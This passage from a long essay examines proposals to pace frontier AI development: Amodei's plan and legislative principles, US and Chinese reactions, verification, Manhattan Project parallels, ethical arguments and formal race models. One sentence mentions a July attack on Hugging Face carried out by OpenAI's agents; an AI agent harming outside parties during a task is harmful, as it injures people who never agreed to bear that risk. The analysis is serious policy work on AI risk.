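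His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

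In November Amodei turned part of the plan into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
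- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training or use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

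The waiting period would slow a fast cycle of AI development much more than a slow one. If AI systems could build a successor in 30 days, there could be about twelve generations in a year, and a 60-day wait between them would cut that to about four. If each generation took 300 days, the same wait would make the cycle only a fifth longer. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the rule would have little effect until AI research began to accelerate out of control.

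Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expected that rules for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies. These objections are reasons to design the agency carefully, but they don't make it any less possible to have one.

Amodei's rivals welcomed the September plan. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace AI development, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the plan the "right path forward". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's comment didn't include a policy. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

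Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, is less impressed by the endorsements. He writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that none of them named a rate of progress, so they committed no one to anything. By his account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had phoned the president only the month before and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. If that is accurate, Musk endorsed a general idea in September after opposing a specific proposal in August.

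Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to produce less may be forming a cartel. By November 2026, Seul, Kully and Serafino were advising companies on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. David Sacks replies that the two leading labs need nobody's permission to slow down. That is true of each lab acting alone, but the legal risk arises when they agree to slow down together.

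### What the governments answered

President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

The reaction in China was hostile too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports as well as an agreement, and hopes that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto. Sinha sees the same difficulty, since the plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chinese officials have little reason to sign an agreement if they think its purpose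 is to keep them behind.

Mowshowitz finds Amodei's position reasonable. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take sensible precautions. Export controls might even help bring about an agreement if Chinese leaders came to think they could not win, but they might also convince those leaders that they have to build everything themselves as fast as possible.

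Bessent's remark shows how the belief that nobody can stop the race may be partly self-fulfilling. American officials expect China to continue, so they won't pause. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the United States, both predictions will be correct, but neither government will have found out whether the other would have accepted a deal.

The American and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, some years before they agreed to limit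 their missiles.

### The trouble with checking software

An agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none, since the honest developers would slow down while the others caught up. Arms control offers some precedents. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements, Amodei's model for his speed limit, capped missiles, which satellites could count.

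Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, similarly argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the hardware has many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues while the rest pause might take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

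Governments could instead limit things that inspectors can see, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the electricity it uses. But AI also improves when researchers find better methods, which need no extra chips. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power of any training run, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every year. After three years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed eight times the cap when the treaty began. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would have to guess how fast methods had improved, because some of the improvements might be secret.

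Embedded evaluators could see more. With access to a company's logs, they could check when it first used a new model in its research, so a waiting period is easier to enforce than a general limit on speed. But Sinha doubts that they would be independent. AI companies would invite and contract their own evaluators, whereas the banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work for the regulator. Evaluators at American companies also couldn't report on what Chinese companies are doing unless China admitted evaluators too.

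The blog Continuations answers that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, but still built a system for verifying limits on nuclear weapons that has held for more than fifty years. Anthropic also thinks verification may be possible in principle, but says that earlier systems took decades to build and that there isn't that much time. The short time is a good reason to begin at once, and partial checks might be enough at first, since countries agreed to the test ban before they had a method of detecting underground explosions.

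### What it means to ask for a joint slowdown

Now that the labs have asked for a slowdown, they can no longer use "inevitable" to mean that developers are unable to stop. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that the world must coordinate because no individual actor is *willing* to stop alone, which leaves open that they could. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

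That position is coherent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, though both would gain if both stopped. Anthropic's conditional offer suggests a more hopeful situation, in which some labs would rather stop if they could be sure the others would too, so reliable verification might be all they need. But it also means that powerful AI arrives unless developers and governments agree otherwise, so its arrival depends partly on the developers themselves.

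A lab that justifies building AI by saying others would build it anyway should be doing what it can to change that. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for the tools to do so, and the evaluators are a start on one of them. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. And according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. A company may sincerely want a joint limit and still oppose a particular bill. But if it opposes most of the limits that would bind it, it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody can limit the race.

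### The German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb also feared that somebody worse would build one before them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, was the first to see how a nuclear chain reaction might work. In the summer of 1939, after German chemists had discovered fission, he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. They warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, and mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

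The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the best physicists in the world and had started early. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, and the Allies didn't learn this for more than two years. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the German scientists had achieved.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project in 1944, worked on the bomb because he thought the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have one too and threaten to strike back. He never imagined that the Allies would drop it, "not even against the Germans", as he wrote in a passage quoted by Miller (2005). When it became clear that there would be no German bomb, he no longer had a reason to stay, and he left in December 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist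 to leave the project on moral grounds at that point. American officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) described working on the bomb as traumatic and asked why his colleagues hadn't left when the German threat disappeared. The Nuclear Museum reproduces his answer. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, relates that some agreed with him that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 organised a petition against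 using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

A safety-focused lab should worry about how easily the Manhattan Project carried on after its original reason had gone. By then the project had a large staff and a great deal of money, and its members had found other reasons to continue. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined because of Germany and did not reconsider that decision, though they weren't unusually careless people. A lab could guard against this by stating in advance which discovery would make it stop, as Rotblat in effect had.

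The comparison fails in several ways, though. Szilard had to guess at a secret programme, and captured papers later showed that it was never a serious effort. AI companies can buy and test their rivals' products, so they already know that OpenAI and Google have serious efforts. If the claim that others would build it anyway turns out to be false, the more likely reason will be that they agreed to stop.

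The danger also differs from that of the atomic bomb. Rotblat wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, which makes sense because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. An AI system that its developers can't control isn't deterred by another such system, and may be most dangerous to the country that built it. If the worry is about an enemy with an AI it can control, the deterrence argument applies again, but then the lab is preparing for a conflict between states and should say so.

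Building the atomic bomb also helped others to get one. Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which in 1949 tested a bomb very similar to the American design. Soviet scientists would have succeeded without him, but later. AI developers may also help their rivals, who can distill or steal their models. A developer who builds dangerous AI first because others would build it anyway may therefore help those others build it sooner.

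### If someone else would do it

Even if another developer would build the same dangerous system at about the same time, it is still an open question whether that would justify building it.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in his critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his colleague replies that if he refuses, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to a man without scruples, who would pursue the research with greater zeal.

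A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family gains and weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong, and that even if it were right, it couldn't be as obvious as utilitarians make it seem. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. If George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the most useful thing to do, he becomes a mere channel between other people's projects and the best outcome, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

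An employee who joins a lab's safety team, or takes a chip designer's post that would otherwise go to someone more eager, is in much the same position as George, but a new lab is not. George takes the job in place of the zealous man, whereas OpenAI went on building after Anthropic entered the frontier. George also helps by working slowly. A safety-focused lab that has to keep up with the leaders can't do that, so it must do good in some other way, through safer systems or its influence.

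Williams's own objection, which is about integrity, fits these labs poorly. George hates the work, but Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and went into the field partly for that reason, so he has no lifelong opposition to betray. If integrity were the main issue, an enthusiast would be freer to build dangerous AI than someone who dreaded it, which can't be right. The better objections are about the people who might be harmed.

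### When the difference is small

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse more directly in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that it can be sound when somebody else would do the same thing and refusing would have no other good effect. But he thought people use it too quickly and often mistake a small difference for none.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The next week the bandits have doubts about harming anyone, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that a bandit who takes a hundred unnoticeable beans does as much harm as one who takes a whole bowl, so each tiny harm has to count as a fraction of the large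 one.

A lab may change the outcome only by degree. Suppose it brings powerful AI forward by two months and thereby raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice the increase, but with eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives. The lab can't dismiss that as no difference, although it may be able to show that its care saves more lives than that.

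Estimating a lab's effect is harder when other labs can replace it, because the labs' individual effects don't add up to their combined effect. In a hypothetical case with five labs, powerful AI would come two months later if any one stopped, because the others would fill the gap, but five years later if all of them stopped. The five labs' estimates of their own effects would total only ten months, which leaves out more than four years of the delay.

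A lab should use the two-month figure when deciding whether to stop alone and the five-year figure when deciding whether to support an agreement. Each of the five labs can truthfully say that it makes little difference by itself, even though all five together make a very large one, and each can point to the other four. Altman pointed to Google in his 2015 email, and American officials now point to China.

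### The answer from consequences

If only the outcome matters, the lab should enter whenever that lowers the total risk. A consequentialist can make this sound very strong by arguing that lowering the chance of human extinction from 20% to 19% saves eighty million lives in expectation, and that a founder who refuses to enter in order to stay innocent puts his own innocence above those lives.

This argument is serious, and I don't think the wish to avoid personal involvement in harm answers it. But it works only if the small estimated benefit is real. The founders who estimate that benefit want to build AI, and several of them have become very rich by doing so. Even without these incentives, selection would favour optimistic estimates. If ten groups make honest but uncertain estimates, the groups that enter will be those whose estimates were most favourable to entering, and some will have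 erred in that direction. A careful consequentialist should therefore want a good margin for error before acting on a small estimated benefit.

She should also count the effect of the example on others, since every lab that enters a race it calls dangerous makes it easier for the next one to do so. That effect may be small, but the one percentage point she is weighing it against is small too.

### The answer from duty

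Other philosophers hold that we may not do certain things to people even to prevent something worse. On this view, building a system that kills people is a different act from failing to stop somebody else from building one. Most of us accept some such distinction. We wouldn't excuse a man for poisoning a well because his neighbour had been about to use a stronger poison.

Most AI risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it. The July attack on Hugging Face is a small example, since the company wasn't a customer for anything OpenAI's agents were doing. Sinha uses this to answer the claim that customers will punish unsafe companies, because customers' choices don't account for harm to strangers. Courts can award damages afterwards, but after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to pay or collect them.

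A ban on imposing any risk without consent would be absurd, because it would rule out driving. We accept the risks that drivers impose on us because they are small, nearly everyone gains from driving, and the law sets limits and requires insurance. None of these conditions yet holds for building AI that carries a risk of several percent of killing everyone.

The lab's best reply is that other developers already put people at risk, and that its entry lowers everyone's risk. If a villager has a 20% chance of drowning in a flood and a stranger's untested dam would cut that to 19%, she has reason to be glad of the dam even though it may burst. Many philosophers who take duties seriously allow this kind of reasoning, at least when each person's own prospects improve.

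But the villager might ask to see the calculations, and she might prefer that everybody upstream stop releasing water. Similarly, people who would choose Anthropic over a more careless lab haven't thereby agreed that either should build superintelligence. The lab can claim their hypothetical consent only if it's impossible to stop everyone. Whether it's impossible is a factual question, but the lab's own lobbying can affect the answer, so that lobbying also bears on whether the lab is justified in building.

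Sinha mentions the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that pessimistic forecasts should take precedence when the stakes are irreversible. He also recognizes that under this rule, a large enough imagined harm will justify any pause. The case for racing has the same weakness, because a frightening enough rival will justify building anything, and the rival is usually described by the developer who wants to build.

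Someone who takes this view might still permit a lab to enter the field if it published its estimate of the danger, let outsiders check that estimate, and supported a law that could stop every lab's work, including its own. Amodei's November principles would give a public authority that power, and he writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Until some government adopts such a law, the people who bear the risk cannot refuse it.

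## Whether one more careful competitor makes the race more dangerous

A lab that says its entry lowers everyone's risk is predicting how its rivals will behave. They might copy its precautions, or they might hurry because they have one more competitor. Since 2013, researchers have been building mathematical models of how competition makes rivals hurry. In most of these models, more competitors mean more danger, but few include a competitor who joins the race to make it safer.

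### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple model of a race that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 therefore loses to one with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

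Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses safety s, and the second team then has two options:

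- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it.
- It can overtake. To do so it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ / e or 1, whichever is smaller, without making it worthwhile to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

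With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Lowering the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If the leader chose a higher safety than that, the second team would overtake it. At a safety of 0.8, for example, the second team's expected payoff would be 0.4 if it let the leader win and almost 0.5 if it overtook.

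### What distrust does

Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity affects how careful the leader can be. A leader with a rival close behind may have to cut its precautions even if it would be happy for the rival to succeed.

A lab convinced that only it can be trusted with powerful AI acts as a high-enmity player, however unselfish it is. Musk's view in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news is an example. Milder doubts that look like ordinary prudence can have a similar effect. If a lab has no enmity but thinks its rival's system is only half as likely to work as the rival claims, it values the rival's victory at half of s, exactly as if its enmity were 0.5. People who worry most about AI safety are likely to have such doubts about other people's methods, and in this model the doubts make them race harder.

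OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that was closer to AGI has the opposite effect, because it amounts to almost zero enmity towards that project. A leader who believed the promise could take more precautions. A pledge by the winner to share its profits might also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a pledge to the same model, which makes losing less bad.

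*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the beliefs that make enmity high. It is mainly about powerful countries, and it opposes the view that self-interest requires them to build AGI before their competitors. It argues that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. It also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and considers international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, a workable alternative.

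The doubt about whether the winner could dominate the others matters most here, because a lab that expects to keep its independence if it loses has less reason to take large risks to win. A lab that hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage undermines this reassurance by giving its competitors reason to think that losing would be final.

### More teams and more information

To study the effect of the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small, but when μ is large, capability decides the race and skipping precautions helps little. The table shows the results of their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

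| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

*Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.*

If every team knows every team's capability, adding teams makes a disaster more likely. With μ at 1, a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%, because the best team's average lead over the second falls from a third to a quarter. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk (second row), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

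The claim in the paper's summary that information increases the danger holds when the comparison is with complete ignorance, but it isn't always safer for teams to keep their capabilities secret from one another. In the table, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when μ is 1 and much safer when μ is 5. Today's labs are closest to the last row, since they can test one another's released models but can only guess at what their rivals haven't released.

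### Splitting the industry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but delays its arrival. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the winning system is more dangerous.

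They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI goes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Many founders of safety-focused labs have reasoned in much the same way, but in this model a firm doesn't have to be especially careful to reach that conclusion.

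The number of firms also determines whether more money makes AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer, because they can afford more safety work as well as more speed.

One of the three, Polborn, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. They all end up at the same level of activity, and whether a given level can last depends only on the most reckless player. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

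If Polborn's earlier model is right, a careful lab does the most harm when it enters a field with only one developer. The founding of OpenAI came close to this, since it ended Hassabis's hope of gathering the best developers in one team. Anthropic entered when OpenAI and DeepMind were already racing. Its entry should have mattered less under Polborn's earlier model, but should have made things worse under the 2026 model.

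The 2026 model fits Anthropic's founding unusually well in one respect, because Anthropic's founders took their skills from one frontier lab to another. But the pool of resources wasn't fixed, since Anthropic also raised a great deal of new money, some of which might never have gone into AI otherwise. In the model, new money may improve safety if the number of firms stays the same, but if it comes with an extra firm, that firm also adds competitive pressure.

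### A race with numbers in it

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among labs during a takeoff, the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

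Gan's example starts with three labs that put half their computing power into this research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and uses them as illustrations, not estimates.

| Labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
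| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Gan's illustrative figures.*

An additional lab gives every lab one more rival to take the prize from and shrinks the share of the danger that each lab counts as its own. The second effect depends on Gan's assumption that the total hazard stays the same and is divided among the labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, a lab may slow down when others join, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, at least in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

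A lower starting risk makes the race less harmful but doesn't remove the problem. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe for three racing labs at 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of the 69 at the higher starting risk.

### When restraint can last

Gan's labs each choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises steadily at a rate that neither firm controls. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above this threshold. It can then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

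Suppose that two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 40% a year if both race, and that the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can advance. If both keep to the threshold, they give up 20 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile for them only if racing carries a hazard of at least 20% a year.

One firm might gain by running ahead even when both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed isn't. In between, both are equilibria, and what the firms do depends on what they expect from each other. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

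In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader goes a certain distance above the threshold and then pauses. The follower's speed does no direct harm, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. This gives some support to a lab that stays just behind the frontier, although the leader may stop pausing when the follower catches up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, and knowing a rival's position helps a team judge how much safety it has to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use that knowledge to catch a rival that breaks the truce, and the prospect of being caught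 can deter the rival from breaking it.

### An entrant who wants everyone to be safe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team wants its own system to be safe, because a disaster is worth nothing to it. A team cuts precautions only when another would otherwise overtake it. A new lab therefore can't distinguish itself simply by wanting safety more, but it can differ in how much it minds losing. A small extension of the formula shows the effect of that difference.

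Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead of its only rival, whose enmity is 1, and a third lab then enters. The leader now has to divide its lead over each rival by that rival's enmity, and the smallest result is the most caution it can take.

| Entrant | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
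| 0.1 behind the leader, enmity one third or less | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 ahead of the old leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 ahead of the old leader | 0.5 | 50% |

*Illustrative figures. Every lab except the entrant has an enmity of 1.*

An entrant close behind the leader does no harm if it doesn't much mind losing. If it thinks the leader's success would be a disaster, the leader has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead, which brings about something close to what the entrant fears. When the entrant takes the lead, its good intentions make no difference, because a distrustful rival is now behind it and it can be only as safe as its lead allows. It improves on the old leader only if it is more than 0.3 ahead.

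This version leaves out the main thing a safety-focused lab hopes to contribute, which is making safety easier for everyone. In the model, that would resemble a higher μ, because a team would gain little speed by skipping easy precautions. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 5 cuts the risk from 42% to 10%. Gan's results are a reason to expect a smaller benefit. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs in his model race faster, and the extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

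A model can also represent conscience as concern for people outside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits, but they note in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted any of society's losses. In the model in *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), a race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and Tan calculates how much legal liability that would take. That much liability would make a selfish lab behave somewhat like a conscientious one, provided that someone would survive to enforce it.

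Gan calculates that if all three labs still competed for the prize but each counted all of the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If only one lab were careful and cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57%. That 18-point reduction is about a quarter of what a rule holding all three labs to the same low level would achieve.

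Those figures compare a careful lab with a reckless one in its place. The question of entry calls for a comparison with a race the lab never joined. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 57% when a third that barely moves joins them. This comparison is rough, because Gan's way of dividing the hazard makes the two racing labs care less about the danger they create once there is a third. But it shows how much the case for entry depends on whether the lab replaces a careless competitor or joins the existing ones.

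Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider the closest case to a safety-focused entrant, "cautious public entry", in which a government project puts safety before speed. They find that it can improve the outcome in some environments by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private rivals to be more careful. They also find that if one company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all of them better off.

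A private lab can't easily copy either example. A government can keep funding a project that falls behind, while a company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors. Rivals must also believe the commitment. Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally was a step toward such a commitment, but the company dropped it in 2026, so its rivals would have reason to doubt a similar promise now.

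### An experiment with human players

Nobody can run these races with real AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports a much simpler race with people recruited online. The experiment builds on models such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where teams decide in each round whether to follow safety precautions.

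Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

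The expected score from unsafe development depended heavily on the maximum risk. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 7 if it was 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Their preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' willingness to gamble, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The paper is also inconsistent about the group with a maximum risk of 10%. According to one caption, these players chose unsafe development less often than the others, but the regression estimates indicate that they chose it more often.

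The finding in the title is weak, and it comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these results. In their fullest model, if both players had just chosen safe development, each step further ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26% (p = 0.048). When they left out what the player had done in the first round, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

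The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high when the rival had just done so. But in the analysis planned in advance, the odds rose by only about a third and the result fell just short of statistical significance, so even this link is uncertain.

If people tend to match their rival's last move, a careful competitor might make a race less dangerous, since the others would copy its caution. But the experiment had no third player who entered later, so it can't show whether an extra competitor helps or harms. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk. In a real AI race, the careful company may suffer for what the careless one does, which gives it less reason to hold back.

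### The charge against Anthropic

The claim that Anthropic sped up AI development starts with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI, on GPT-3 and on how predictably models improve with size. That work showed any company with enough money that it could make progress by buying more chips and data, without a new idea.

Defenders can reply that others would have found this out. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI. Somebody would probably have tried a much larger model before long. It is hard to say whether that would have taken one year or three, and two extra years for alignment research might have been valuable. The episode shows that concern about safety didn't prevent careful people at an existing frontier lab from speeding up the field, but it doesn't show what happened when they founded another.

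Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude is the best evidence on the other side. It didn't prevent the race, but it was a poor test of whether rivals respond to restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms slow down because a competitor has convincingly committed to doing so, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can react only to what they see. Anthropic explained in its 2023 core views that it had kept Claude back, but OpenAI had already released ChatGPT by then and could hardly have matched a pause that hadn't been announced.

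The argument intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. Some people concerned about AI safety thought the company had broken a promise to stay just behind the leaders. Others answered that Anthropic had never published such a promise. They also pointed out that GPT-4, which Claude 3 had overtaken on some tests, was a year old, so OpenAI was probably preparing something better.

It is harder to settle whether Claude 3 made other companies hurry than whether Anthropic broke a promise, which is a question about its honesty. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, which is too little time to develop such a model from scratch, so Claude 3 could have affected little more than its launch date. The effect on later models could have been larger. A company that sees a smaller competitor catch up may raise its budget for the next two years, and outsiders would notice only that progress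 was generally faster.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle it

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, when Anthropic arguably took the lead for the first time. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have sped up progress, but any of several other changes at about the same time could have done so without it. OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, the largest technology companies greatly increased their spending on data centres, and AI systems began to do more of the programming at the labs. New competitors also appeared, including Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers who had no stated aim of making the race safer.

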